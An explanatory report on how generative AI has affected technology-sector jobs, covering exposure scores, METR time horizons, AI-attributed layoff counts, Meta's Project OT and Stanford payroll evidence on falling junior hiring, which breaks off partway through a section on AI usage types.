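# AI and jobs in technology firms: junior hiring, senior pay, content moderation and customer support

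## What does it mean for AI to replace a worker, and how would anyone know?

Since 2022 technology firms have cut staff and hired fewer beginners. Over the same period they adopted generative AI, software that produces text, images or computer code on request. Economists disagree about how much AI contributed to the cuts, because many firms had also hired heavily during the pandemic and borrowing became more expensive in 2022. The dispute is mostly about junior workers, those in the first years of a career. It also covers the pay of senior workers and the future of two occupations that AI firms targeted early: content moderators, who remove forbidden posts from online platforms, and customer support agents.

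Economists call it displacement when a machine takes over work that people were paid to do, so firms employ fewer people to do it. Machines can take over a good deal of work without any fall in employment, and looking inside a single job helps explain why.

### Jobs, tasks and customers

A job is a bundle of tasks. A software developer writes code, tests it, reviews colleagues' code, works out what customers need and fixes the product when it fails. *AI and jobs*, a review of theory and evidence by del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues (2025), describes the task framework that most economists now use to study automation. In this framework, a firm compares the cost of a worker with the cost of a machine for each task and picks the cheaper. AI substitutes for workers when it does their tasks in their place. It complements them when it makes their remaining work more valuable. This happens because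 the product needs every task done, so a machine that speeds up one task makes the people who do the rest more useful.

A hypothetical team has ten developers who each work 1,600 hours a year. Each new feature takes them 100 hours, of which 60 go to writing and testing code and 40 to deciding what to build, reviewing and talking to customers. The team therefore finishes 160 features a year. The firm then buys an AI tool that does 20 hours of the coding on each feature. A feature now needs 80 hours of human work, and if customers want the same 160 features, eight developers can supply them.

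Customers may buy more, however, if the saving reaches them as a lower price. How much more depends on the price elasticity of demand, roughly the percentage by which purchases rise when the price falls by one percent. If pay is the team's only cost, the tool is nearly free and the price falls in proportion to cost, then the price drops by 20% and the firm needs 10 × 0.8^(1 − ε) developers, where ε is the elasticity. The team shrinks if the elasticity is below 1 and grows if it is above 1.

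| Elasticity and cost of the tool | Price | Features sold | Developers needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, tool nearly free | −20% | 160 | 8 |
| 0.5, tool nearly free | −20% | 179 | 8.9 |
| 1, tool nearly free | −20% | 200 | 10 |
| 2, tool nearly free | −20% | 250 | 12.5 |
| 2, tool costs 15 hours' pay per feature | −5% | 177 | 8.9 |

The last row is an example of what economists call "so-so automation". The tool is only slightly cheaper than the people whose hours it takes, so the firm buys it but barely lowers its own prices and gains few new customers. An expensive, mediocre tool can therefore reduce employment more than a cheap, very good one.

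Headcount, the number of people a firm employs at a given moment, can also stay the same when the mix of workers changes. Suppose six juniors write and test the code and four seniors do everything else. When sales rise to 200 features, the firm needs five juniors and five seniors. It still employs ten people, so headcount alone doesn't show that the tool has substituted for a junior and complemented the seniors.

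The arithmetic leaves out new kinds of work that a technology may create, which can offset some of the losses. It also ignores the transition from one settled state to another. del Rio-Chanona and colleagues point out that most versions of the task framework do the same, assuming that people who lose their tasks move smoothly to other work, when in practice many are unemployed for a time.

### How a firm shrinks

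If an AI tool lets a firm manage with eight developers instead of ten, the firm can dismiss two or wait for people to leave. If one developer resigns each year and the firm leaves the vacancies unfilled, it reaches eight in two years without dismissing anyone. A growing firm that had planned to add two developers may buy the tool instead and stay at ten.

These decisions leave different evidence. A dismissal usually comes with a notice and sometimes with a public reason. When a firm leaves a vacancy unfilled, its records show headcount falling while separations (all departures, both dismissals and resignations) stay at their usual level. A post that the firm never opened does not appear in payroll records, and a researcher can detect it only by estimating how many people the firm would otherwise have employed.

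Dismissals hurt people who already have jobs, while unfilled vacancies and positions that are never opened hurt people looking for work, many of whom have just left university. Even an accurate count of layoffs could therefore miss most of AI's effect on junior workers.

### Exposure scores

Few firms publish which tasks they have handed to AI, so most researchers start by giving each occupation an AI exposure score, which measures how many of its tasks AI could do or is already used for. The score does not measure whether anyone lost a job.

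*GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou, Manning and colleagues, 2023) introduced the score that later studies use most. It starts with O*NET, a US government database that breaks 1,016 occupations down into 19,265 tasks. Raters judged whether a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, would at least halve the time a person needs for each task without lowering the quality. They marked a task E1 if the model alone would do that, E2 if it would take further software built around the model, and E0 if neither would be enough. The main score counts an E1 task in full and an E2 task as half. An occupation with ten equally important tasks, of which three are E1, four E2 and three E0, scores 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.5.

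On this measure, about 80% of US workers are in occupations with at least a tenth of their tasks exposed, and 19% are in occupations with more than half exposed. These figures depend heavily on the half weight given to E2 tasks. When Eloundou and colleagues counted only E1 tasks, 2.3% of occupations had half their tasks exposed; when they counted E2 tasks in full, 47.3% did. The human raters knew language models well but knew very little about most of the occupations. The researchers used GPT-4 as a second rater, and it gave the same label as the humans about two-thirds of the time.

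Eloundou and colleagues did not try to distinguish tools that help workers from tools that replace them. In the invented team above, the developers have the same exposure whether the firm ends up with eight of them or twelve.

Researchers can also build a score from what people do with AI. For the Anthropic Economic Index, researchers at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, match users' conversations with Claude to O*NET tasks. Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink (2026) note in *What Jobs Can AI Learn?* that this work and a similar analysis of conversations with Copilot both found AI use concentrated in information work. Usage data record behaviour that Eloundou's raters had to guess. But each dataset covers only one company's customers, and it may miss firms that build AI into their own systems.

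Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink built a forward-looking index of exposure to AI, based on how well each task suits reinforcement learning, which trains a model through repeated attempts at a task and rewards success. The method works best where a computer can simulate the task and check the result. They had an AI model rate 17,951 tasks, giving zero to any that need a human body and scoring the others on eight properties, such as how easy the outcome is to verify. On their scale of 0 to 100, mid-level workers were the most exposed, at 42.9, compared with 37.0 for entry-level workers and 34.2 for executives.

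That ranking is weaker evidence than it seems against the expectation that AI will hit beginners first, because Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink gave every worker the score of their occupation. Mid-level workers score high because of their occupations, and a junior developer gets the same score as a senior one. Eloundou's scores work the same way. If firms are hiring fewer junior developers and keeping the senior ones, exposure scores alone cannot explain why.

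The measures also disagree more than their overall correlation suggests. Across all occupations, the reinforcement-learning index and Eloundou's main score (with GPT-4 as rater) have a correlation of 0.91, largely because both score physical work near zero. When Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink kept only tasks that a person can do on a computer, the correlation dropped to 0.38, and the index's correlation with the human ratings was slightly negative. They also cite a replication by Yin and colleagues, who gave Eloundou's instructions to three newer AI models. The models agreed on only 57% to 73% of the labels, and average exposure ranged from 0.14 to 0.51 depending on the model.

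del Rio-Chanona and colleagues add a more basic objection. Every score takes today's way of working as given, although firms often reorganise the work when they adopt a new technology, and none takes account of costs, laws or whether firms will want the tool. Exposure is useful for sorting occupations into those where an effect of AI is more likely and those where it is less so. Most of the employment studies use it in just that way.

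### How long a task can AI complete?

Exposure scores also become outdated. Eloundou's raters had in mind the models available through ChatGPT in early 2023. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tracks how models have changed since then using a measure called the time horizon.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how METR estimates an AI model's time horizon. METR pays skilled professionals to complete self-contained tasks, most of them in software, and records how long they take. It then runs AI models on the same tasks and fits a curve that predicts a model's chance of success from the human time. The time horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50%. A two-hour horizon indicates how hard a task the model can manage, not how long it works, since the model usually finishes several times faster than a person.

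In March 2025, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Ziegler, Barnes and Chan, 2025) put the horizon of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then one of the best models, at around 50 minutes, meaning it could complete tasks that take a person about that long. METR added much longer tasks and updated the measurement in November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). By then, recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the length of task that the best models can complete was doubling about every 3.6 months, according to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which cites the news site The Information.

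The trend in METR's time horizons is more certain than any one model's horizon. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reran the analysis with the uncertainty in the human times included. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, while plausible errors in the human times could shift a given model's horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier for models than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

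A model with a time horizon of a working week cannot necessarily stand in for an employee for a week. METR compares models with a capable newcomer, such as a new hire or a freelancer, who lacks colleagues' knowledge of the project. Its tasks also have clear instructions and results that a computer can score, unlike the work in most jobs. When METR tried work that calls for judgment, the models did worse. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, although the newest models had come close to the required standard. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on actual tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the group's standard for its employees.

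The comparison with a new hire matters for junior jobs. METR's newcomer differs from an established employee in having less context, and a beginner has little context too.

### Difference-in-differences

Exposure scores and time horizons describe what AI could do. To measure its effect on employment, researchers have to estimate how many people firms would have employed without it, since nobody can observe that number. They usually use difference-in-differences, which compares the change over time in an affected group with the change in an unaffected one.

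Suppose a group of employers had 1,000 junior developers and 1,000 junior nurses in October 2022, and three years later had 850 developers and 1,050 nurses. The drop of 150 developers includes the effects of AI and of everything else that happened in those years. Nursing is much less exposed to AI, so a researcher uses the gain of 50 nurses to estimate how the number of developers would have changed without AI. The estimated effect of AI is −150 − 50 = −200 developer jobs.

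The estimate assumes that, without AI, the number of jobs in the two groups would have changed by the same amount. Suppose instead that higher interest rates alone would have removed 120 developer jobs and no nursing jobs. Without AI there would have been 1,000 + 50 − 120 = 930 developers, so AI's true effect is −80, and the estimate includes 120 job losses that AI did not cause.

Researchers test the assumption by looking at earlier years. If developers and nurses moved together from 2015 to 2021, it becomes more believable, though this test would miss a shock that began in 2022. A better safeguard is to compare groups that went through the same shock, such as junior and senior developers in the same firm. The Stanford payroll study that began much of the current debate compares age groups inside firms for this reason. Even then, a hiring freeze affects juniors first, whatever its cause,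 because they are the people the firm has not yet hired. Other researchers compare adopters, firms that have bought or deployed an AI tool, with firms that have not. This comes closer to isolating the effect of AI, but adopters may already have been different.

### Timeline

Parallel movement is hard to defend for technology firms mainly because of timing. ChatGPT appeared about eight months after interest rates began to rise, so a study that compares data from before and after November 2022 is also, roughly, comparing periods of low and high interest rates. Coding agents came more than two years after ChatGPT, so they cannot explain a fall in hiring that was already under way in 2023.

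- 2020 to early 2022: Use of online services jumps during the pandemic and technology firms recruit fast. Hiring beyond what firms later found they needed is known as overhiring.
- March 2022: The US Federal Reserve starts raising interest rates from near zero. By July 2023 its main rate is above 5%.
- November 2022: OpenAI releases ChatGPT.
- January 2023: By this date companies, and not only individual programmers, can buy GitHub Copilot, an assistant that suggests code as a developer types.
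- 2025: Coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex come into wide use. A developer describes a task, and the agent edits the files, runs the tests and corrects its own mistakes.
- 2026: Agents outgrow the tests. In May METR warns that its existing tasks cannot reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, and in November it publishes results on longer ones.

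## How many layoffs do companies blame on AI, and how far is that reason true?

Two organisations count the announced layoffs that US employers blame on AI. Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a Chicago firm that helps dismissed workers find new jobs, publishes a monthly tally of announced job cuts, sorted by the employer's stated reason. The investment bank Goldman Sachs keeps its own count of corporate layoffs attributed to AI. Neither checks whether the reason is true.

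### The two counts

Employers announced 692,510 job cuts in the first eleven months of 2026 (Blumenfeld, 2026, *Challenger Report*). They named AI as a reason for 142,393 of them, about one in five, according to Human Resources Director's *AI job cuts near 21,000, the highest monthly total since May* (2026), which uses the same tally. A year earlier, the share was less than one in twenty.

| Period | All announced cuts | Cuts that employers blamed on AI | AI share |
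|---|---|---|---|
| January to November 2025 | 1,170,821 | 54,694 | 4.7% |
| January to November 2026 | 692,510 | 142,393 | 20.6% |
| May 2026 | 97,006 | 38,579 | 39.8% |
| October 2026 | 43,994 | 1,265 | 2.9% |
| November 2026 | 75,321 | 20,992 | 27.9% |

AI's share of cuts rose faster than the number of cuts blamed on AI because total cuts fell by 41%. More than half of that fall came from government bodies, which had announced very large cuts in 2025. If the total had stayed at its 2025 level, AI's share would have been about 12%.

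The monthly figures also swing too much to reflect what AI can do. The number of cuts blamed on AI dropped by 97% between May and October, though models did not get worse. A few large announcements explain the swings better. In November, consumer products companies announced 16,807 cuts, and employers in Ohio announced 15,790, compared with 1,380 a year before. That month Procter & Gamble, which is based in Ohio, said it would shrink its product-supply workforce by 20% to 30% by 2030, naming AI among its reasons. This one company's plan for the next four years therefore probably makes up much of November's AI total. Many of those jobs will last for years, and some may end when people retire.

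*Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Goldman economists Sarah Dong and Joseph Briggs counted 208,000 layoffs attributed to AI from May 2023 through October 2026. Challenger counted about 193,000 from the start of 2023 through October 2026, and the two counts for October alone are almost identical. The agreement shows that both organisations are picking up the same announcements, but it is not further evidence that AI caused the layoffs.

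The layoffs attributed to AI are a very small share of all US layoffs. The Labor Department's monthly survey of employers has recorded between 1.5 and 2 million layoffs and dismissals in a typical month in recent years. At that rate, employers let go 63 to 84 million people over Goldman's 42 months, and the 208,000 attributed to AI are about 0.3% of them. In May, the record month, layoffs attributed to AI were about 2% of an ordinary month's total.

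That comparison understates how much the cuts matter to the industries concerned. Most layoffs in the government survey are small and unannounced, and many are in trades such as construction and restaurants, where people change jobs often. Technology firms announced 178,450 cuts in the first eleven months of 2026, more than any other industry. Their total rose 16% over the year while the national total fell.

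### Why the counts can be too high

Critics call it "AI washing" when a company blames AI for job cuts that have another cause. Companies have an incentive to do this. Saying that they hired too many people in 2021 means admitting a mistake, and citing weak sales gives investors bad news, while saying that AI now does the work promises lower costs and makes the company look modern. Lichtenberg reports that more than half of the information technology companies in the Russell 3000, a broad index of US shares, mentioned AI and labour together on their calls about third-quarter results. Some of those mentions may have been warnings or answers to questions, so the figure doesn't measure how often companies exaggerate.

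Challenger's sorting method can also inflate the AI total. In November it recorded 20,992 cuts under AI and 25,107 under market and economic conditions. It treats these as separate groups that together make up 61% of the month's cuts, so it seems to list each cut under only one reason. If a company gives AI as one reason among several, as Procter & Gamble and the insurer Allstate both did, its whole cut can be counted under AI.

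Some sceptics go further and doubt that AI has raised productivity enough to justify any cuts. *Employment Data Now Showing Signs of AI Taking Human Jobs* (Wilkins, 2026) cites an analysis by the software company ActivTrak, which found that people who used AI at work spent 90 minutes a day longer working than those who didn't. This is weak evidence against displacement, since hours don't measure output, and the staff who remain after a layoff may well work longer to cover their former colleagues' tasks.

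### Why the counts can be too low

Both counts leave out any job that a company cuts without laying someone off. Lichtenberg writes that Goldman's figure omits hiring freezes, vacancies that managers never post, and teams that shrink as people resign.

As of June 2026, Goldman's economists estimated with a statistical model that AI was reducing employment in the industries it affects by about 11,000 jobs a month, net of any jobs it added. The 208,000 announced layoffs come to about 5,000 a month. The two figures cover different periods, and the first depends on an estimate of what employment would have been without AI. But if both are roughly right, firms are losing more jobs by not hiring than by announcing layoffs. In August, Goldman's researchers wrote that AI's drag on hiring was clearly visible in employment data, though only in a narrow set of industries and workers.

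Companies also have reasons to keep AI out of their layoff announcements. Staff who believe they are training their replacements may resist or leave, and customers and politicians may object. The same company can therefore promote its automation to shareholders while playing it down to employees.

### Work that AI already does

When a company blames AI for layoffs, it may mean that AI has taken over the work, that managers expect it to, or that the company needs the money to invest in AI. It may also be using AI to hide another cause. The jobs are unlikely to return if AI has taken over the tasks, but the company may soon be hiring again if managers only guessed that it would.

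The clearest examples of AI taking over work come from customer support, where companies can count the enquiries it resolves. In 2025, for example, the chief executive of the software company Salesforce said that AI agents had allowed it to cut its support staff by thousands. To confirm such a claim, an outsider would want evidence that the company still handles as much work, that quality has held up, and that it has not handed the tasks to contractors or hired again. Companies seldom publish all of that. Allstate's statement that AI was a factor in its job cuts, for instance, does not show which tasks the insurer had automated beforehand.

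### Work that managers expect AI to do

Meta is the best-documented case of a company planning job cuts around what it hoped AI would be able to do. Katie Paul's investigation for Reuters, *Mark Zuckerberg had a bold plan to replace Meta staff with AI* (2026), drew on internal documents and interviews with more than 20 people who knew the company. In January 2026 Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, and his senior managers drew up Project OT (Organisation Transformation). Under the plan, AI agents would take over much of the daily work of thousands of employees, and smaller groups of staff would supervise the agents.

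Meta executives explored scenarios that cut many teams by as much as 60%. According to Politis' *Inside Meta's Failed Plan to Replace Staff with AI*, a summary of the Reuters findings, Meta wanted to replace teams of 10 to 20 specialists with "pods" of three to five people, all with the title "builder". One manager would oversee 30 to 50 staff, and Meta would remove the layers of middle management. The idea came partly from start-ups in Asia that Meta executives had visited the year before. By June at least 11 units were working in pods.

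Meta planned to lay people off in two waves, in May and November. One human-resources executive expected the cuts to match or exceed the 25% of staff that Meta had let go three years earlier. The company also planned to close open positions and push out people it rated as poor performers, neither of which would show up in a count of announced layoffs.

On the evening of 19 May, hours before Meta's first wave of layoffs, Zuckerberg dropped the wave planned for November. The next day Meta laid off about 8,000 people, a tenth of its staff. In the same week it moved 7,000 people into AI roles (Stan, 2026, *Zuckerberg's plan to replace staff with AI lasted four months*).

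Reuters could not establish why Zuckerberg changed his mind. Employees were in open revolt by then, and the share of favourable answers in Meta's internal staff survey fell from 74% to 55% over the period. Some investors were also questioning what Meta was getting for its spending on AI.

Meta's own data gave it another reason to hesitate. Code changes to its internal platforms rose by 220% in a year, while changes that reached users rose by only 36%. The gap fits the task framework, since faster coding does not speed up the rest of a developer's job. Some of the extra code may also have been of little use.

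A 36% increase is still large. If Meta's staff had stayed the same size and each change were worth as much as before, the company could have shipped the previous year's number of changes with about 26% fewer people. That is well short of the 60% cut that executives had explored for many teams. Quality also seems to have suffered. Major technical and security incidents rose by 40%, and the time staff spent resolving them rose by 70%.

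AI was only one possible cause of those incidents. Gergely reports in *The Pulse*, an issue of a newsletter for software engineers, that around the time of the layoffs Meta moved a further 20% to 30% of the engineers on its infrastructure and product teams to labelling data for AI training. Some teams lost 30% to 40% of their people and struggled to keep up, and some lost the engineers who knew their systems best. He also says that a team of three to five is too small to share emergency duty, which he thinks takes at least six people. Start-ups with very small teams have usually grown slowly and never had to absorb a sudden loss of knowledge.

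Meta confirmed that Project OT existed and that its most drastic scenarios cut some teams by up to 60%, but said it never intended to cut the whole company by that much. It said the scenarios always included moving people to other work, and that it never assumed it would carry out all of them. It described the project as an effort to cut costs, redesign teams and move staff into priority areas.

The documents are strong evidence that the expectation of automation shaped Meta's plans, but weaker evidence that AI had replaced the 8,000 people who lost their jobs in May. Zuckerberg told staff in July that agents had not progressed as fast as he had anticipated, and predicted that they would improve within three to six months. He had also told staff not to expect more company-wide layoffs in 2026.

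Procter & Gamble's target for 2030 also rests on an expectation. Its four-year plan gives the company time to find out what the technology can do and adjust, whereas Meta tried to change its structure within a year. The longer schedule also lets Procter & Gamble shrink with fewer dismissals.

### Money for AI

To free up money for AI, a company can also cut jobs that AI cannot do. Andy Challenger, an executive at Challenger, Gray & Christmas, said in April 2026 that the money that paid for jobs is going to AI, whether or not AI is replacing the individual jobs. A recruiter or marketing manager dismissed for this reason has in a sense lost a job to AI, even though AI isn't doing the work.

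Meta fits this explanation too. The company reportedly planned to spend at least $130 billion on AI infrastructure in 2026, and analysts expected this to use up all the cash from its operations. If each of the 8,000 jobs cost Meta $400,000 a year, an assumed figure, cutting them would save $3.2 billion, or about 2.5% of that spending. The cuts make more sense as a way to reassure investors that Meta was controlling its other costs than as a way to pay for AI.

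These cuts depend on how much a company spends on AI, so they can happen at firms where AI has not made anyone more productive. Companies may restore the jobs if spending on data centres falls, although those that have learned to manage without them may not.

### AI as cover

It is hard to prove that a company used AI as an excuse without knowing what its managers really thought. Occasionally, though, executives contradict each other in public. When Amazon announced 14,000 corporate job cuts in October 2025, it emphasized AI as a transformative technology in its message to staff. Days later its chief executive, Andy Jassy, told investors that AI was not really driving the cuts, at least not yet. He blamed the company's culture and the layers of management that had built up while it was growing fast. A tally based only on the first message would have counted all 14,000 cuts as AI layoffs.

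More often the two causes are mixed. The payments company Block laid off about 4,000 people, 40% of its workforce, in February 2026. Its chief executive, Jack Dorsey, said that AI tools allowed a much smaller company to do more. But Block's workforce had also more than tripled between the end of 2019 and the end of 2022, which left it unusual room to shrink. The announcement alone doesn't show whether AI tools revealed which jobs Dorsey could cut, or whether he had too many employees and found AI a welcome explanation.

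Meta's history is also a reason for caution about attributing its 2026 layoffs to AI. Gergely notes that the company laid off 25% of its staff in 2022 and 2023 and had hired enough people to return to its 2022 headcount by 2025. Meta made those cuts before coding agents existed.

### What employers must tell the state

Some US states are trying to get better data by asking employers directly. Employers generally have to warn the authorities before a mass layoff, and in March 2025 New York changed its notice form to ask whether technological innovation or automation was a reason. *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job* (Giella, 2026) counts three states with such disclosure rules.

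An employer has little to gain from telling a labour department, as opposed to investors, that it has automated people's jobs, so a ticked box is fairly good evidence that AI played a part. An unticked box is much weaker evidence that it didn't, because the employer may have wanted to avoid publicity or may have put the cut down to restructuring. The question is also narrow, so a company that expects to automate the work next year, or is cutting jobs to pay for data centres, can truthfully leave the box empty. Because the notices cover only large layoffs, they also miss vacancies that a company leaves unfilled, as do the Challenger and Goldman counts.

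From 1 January 2027, employers in California will have to disclose when AI or other automated technology has caused a mass layoff, relocation or closure, according to *California Amends its WARN Act (Again)* (2026), an analysis by the employment law firm Littler. The law does not change the size thresholds, the 60-day notice period or the penalties. KQED's *California Will Soon Require Employers to State It Plainly* (2026) questions whether employers will admit this. Their disclosures will depend largely on how they interpret "caused", since most of the cases above involved several reasons.

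New York's legislature has passed a broader measure, the AI Labor Information Act. It would require private employers to report how AI is affecting their workforce and business practices, according to the New York State Senate's *Hinchey, Bronson, Labor Coalition Call for Signing of AI Labor Information Act* (2026). In August 2026 the bill's sponsors were still calling on Governor Kathy Hochul to sign it. These reports could cover what layoff notices cannot, if they include jobs that companies decided not to fill.

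## Has hiring of junior technology workers fallen?

US firms employ fewer young software developers than they did in late 2022, and a smaller share of advertised developer jobs is open to beginners. The best evidence on employment comes from payroll records. Employment in these records can fall because firms leave vacancies unfilled as well as because they dismiss workers.

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses payroll records to track employment by age and occupation. The three Stanford economists first released the study in August 2025, and the August 2026 version includes data through June 2026. It presents six facts, five about employment and one about pay. The economists describe these as early indicators and do not claim to have measured AI's causal effect.

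### The payroll data

The records come from ADP, which runs the payroll for US firms with more than 26 million workers in total. The economists kept only full-time employees under 70 at firms that appear in every month from January 2021 through June 2026. This left between 3.5 and 5 million people a month.

Because the sample follows the same firms throughout, a company's switch to another payroll provider isn't mistaken for a mass layoff. But it leaves out every firm that opened or closed during the period, so a graduate who joins a new start-up is not counted. The sample also leans towards large firms and includes few with under ten employees.

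The main advantage of the data in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, November 2025 version) is size. They include 250,000 to 350,000 workers aged 22 to 25 each month. The government's monthly household survey reached about 50,000 employed people of all ages, which leaves very few young workers in any one occupation.

About 30% of the payroll records lack a job title. In the 2026 version, the economists filled many of these gaps with the title the same worker had in another month. With these titles filled in, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed occupations was 12% lower in June 2026 than in November 2022. Without them, it was 8% lower.

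### How the study sorts occupations

The economists ranked occupations by Eloundou's main exposure score, as rated by GPT-4, and divided the ranking into five groups. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab, where they work, publishes a monthly dashboard that uses nearly the same method and gives the size of each group.

| Exposure group | Examples | Share of workers in the dashboard sample, November 2022 |
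|---|---|---|
| Least exposed fifth | Freight movers, housekeepers, construction labourers | 6.4% |
| Second fifth | Nursing assistants, cashiers, electricians | 13.7% |
| Third fifth | Registered nurses, shop assistants, truck drivers | 13.9% |
| Fourth fifth | Sales managers, lawyers, graphic designers | 27.7% |
| Most exposed fifth | Software developers, customer service representatives, accountants | 38.3% |

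Each fifth contains the same number of occupations, not workers, which is why the top group has six times as many workers as the bottom one. Most jobs in the top two groups are office jobs, while most in the other three involve physical work, care or serving customers in person. Anything else that hurt office work after 2022 would therefore also create a gap between the groups.

### Total employment and the young

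According to the study, AI has not caused visible job losses across the economy. Total employment in the sample rose by about 6% between November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, and June 2026. It rose by about 4% in the most exposed fifth. These figures somewhat overstate job growth across the economy because the sample includes only firms that survived the whole period. National payroll employment grew by only 3.1%.

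The 22 to 25 age group was the only one to shrink, by about 2%, while the 35 to 40 group grew by 11%. The youngest group makes up less than a tenth of the sample, so even a large change in its employment hardly changes the total.

The second fact, and the study's main finding, is that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths of occupations and rose by about 10% in the other three. For every 1,000 young workers in November 2022, about 570 were in the two most exposed fifths and 430 were in the rest. By June 2026 there were about 507 and 473, a total of 980, which matches the 2% fall in the group's total employment.

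If exposed jobs had grown by 10%, as the others did, the 570 would have become 627. Instead they fell by 11% to 507, which is 19% below 627.

The 19% figure is larger than the fall in jobs. Of the 120 missing workers, 63 are due to a decline since 2022, and the other 57 are workers that exposed occupations would have added if they had kept pace with the comparison group. The calculation is a form of difference-in-differences, and it can count one person twice. If a graduate who would have become a junior accountant takes a job in a shop, the exposed group loses a worker and the comparison group gains one, and both changes widen the gap.

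Older workers provide a partial check, since a slump in an occupation should hurt them too. The table gives the change in employment in the two most exposed fifths relative to the least exposed fifth. The figures come from a separate calculation using firms with records back to January 2018.

| Age | Fourth fifth, in percentage points | Most exposed fifth, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 22 to 25 | −14.5 | −17.9 |
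| 26 to 30 | −6.4 | −4.8 |
| 31 to 34 | −4.5 | −1.4 |
| 35 to 40 | +0.3 | +0.1 |
| 41 to 49 | +6.5 | +3.1 |
| 50 and over | +1.5 | −0.9 |

The figure of −17.9 has a margin of error of about 7 points either way, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. Most of the figures for older groups are too small to distinguish from zero. This pattern is evidence against explanations that would affect every age equally, but not against a general hiring freeze, which would affect beginners first.

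Young workers in the second and third fifths, however, did about as well as those in the least exposed fifth. The drop comes between the third and fourth fifths, roughly where office work begins, rather than growing steadily with exposure. This could mean that AI matters only once it can do a large part of a job, or that something else happened to office jobs. The gap remains in most of the economists' checks for other causes, though it halves when they allow for education.

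### Why the headline number changed

The first version of the study reported a 13% decline, with data through July 2025, and the November 2025 version reported 16%, with data through September. Both figures come from a different method than the 19% figure, so the three together do not establish a steady worsening.

The earlier method was a regression that compared more and less exposed jobs within the same firm in the same month. If a firm cut all its hiring because borrowing had become expensive, the cut affected both kinds of job and dropped out of the comparison. The 19% figure compares simple totals, without that adjustment. When the economists made the same comparison of totals using data through July 2025, they got 15%, so the gap grew from 15% to 19% in eleven months.

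Brynjolfsson and colleagues say they now prefer the simple comparison because it requires no modelling choices. The old estimate had also become less stable. After improving the matching of occupations to exposure scores and filling in missing job titles, they reran the within-firm regression with its original settings. The estimated decline for the most exposed fifth shrank to less than half its earlier size and was no longer statistically significant, while the estimate for the fourth fifth grew slightly. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) accept in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, a summary of the new version, that this raises legitimate questions about how much of the pattern AI caused. The new headline result is more transparent than the old one, but it rules out fewer other explanations.

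The decline has continued. *Canaries Dashboard*, by ADP's chief economist, Nela Richardson, reports that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in highly exposed jobs fell by 4.3% in the year to June 2026, the 33rd consecutive month of year-on-year decline. The dashboard for July reports a fall of 3%, but one better month is little evidence of a change in the trend. Employment of young workers in the least exposed jobs was flat over the year to June, so the gap between the two groups seems to have widened recently mainly because of losses in exposed jobs, and no longer because of growth in the least exposed ones.

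The run of annual declines began in October 2023, more than a year before coding agents came into wide use. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab reports that, with the fullest set of statistical controls, the decline becomes significant only in 2024. It says other factors probably caused the earlier decline.

### Fewer hires, not more departures

The fourth fact is about how the young group shrank. The economists counted a hire when a worker appeared at a firm where they had not been the month before, and a separation when a worker disappeared from a firm. They totaled each over twelve months and divided by the starting headcount.

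The rates at which workers are hired and leave their jobs have both fallen since 2022 for every age group, in what economists call a "low hire, low fire" labour market. The leaving rate for young workers in the jobs most exposed to AI fell at least as much as for those in the least exposed jobs, but a gap in hiring between the two groups opened after 2022.

The number of young developers can fall even when fewer of them leave, if hiring falls by more than departures do. Suppose firms employ 100 young developers, and in a normal year 40 leave and 40 join. If 35 leave the next year and firms hire only 30, the number falls to 95.

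A general slowdown in hiring could produce some of this gap even without AI. Many exposed jobs require a degree, so people enter them at 22 or later, while many warehouse and shop workers already have jobs by then. When hiring slows everywhere, young accountants suffer more because they are still looking for their first job. Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that the gap is similar in occupations that do not require a degree and among 18- to 21-year-olds, although their sample of that age group is small and its numbers fluctuate. They also cite a partly contrary result from Hyman and colleagues, who found some signs of higher layoff rates among AI-exposed graduates in California.

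### Software developers by age

The 19% figure covers all exposed occupations, from developers to receptionists, and barely changes when the economists leave out computer jobs. A chart of software developers by age gives more direct evidence about technology workers. Its six lines, one for each age group, all start at 1 in late 2022, so a line at 0.9 means that the group has 10% fewer developers than it did then. The chart does not show which groups are larger.

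By September 2025 the number of developers aged 22 to 25 was nearly 20% below its late-2022 peak, according to Brynjolfsson and colleagues, while older groups were still growing. This is a fall in headcount, so it is comparable to the 11% fall across exposed occupations, not the 19% shortfall. In percentage terms, the number of young developers fell nearly twice as much as the number of young workers in exposed jobs generally, and in less time.

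The Stanford dashboard, updated in October 2026, still shows a large decline for the youngest developers, modest declines for the next-youngest groups, and growth only among older developers. AI may have started to affect developers with a few years' experience. But the earlier hiring slowdown alone would produce the same result, because a 24-year-old whom no firm hired in 2023 is missing from the 26-to-30 group in 2026. Changes to the data between the two versions may also have contributed.

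Customer service representatives follow a similar pattern, but the split by age does not occur in every occupation. Age makes little difference among stock clerks, whose work is less exposed to AI, and the youngest group has grown the most among home health aides.

### Delegating work and sharing it

The fifth fact concerns whether the kind of AI use matters. It draws on the Anthropic Economic Index, which sorts conversations with Claude into types. Automation, in which AI substitutes for the person's work, includes telling the model to reformat a document or pasting in one error message after another until a script works. Complementary use includes improving a draft over several rounds, asking for an explanation or having the model check finished work.

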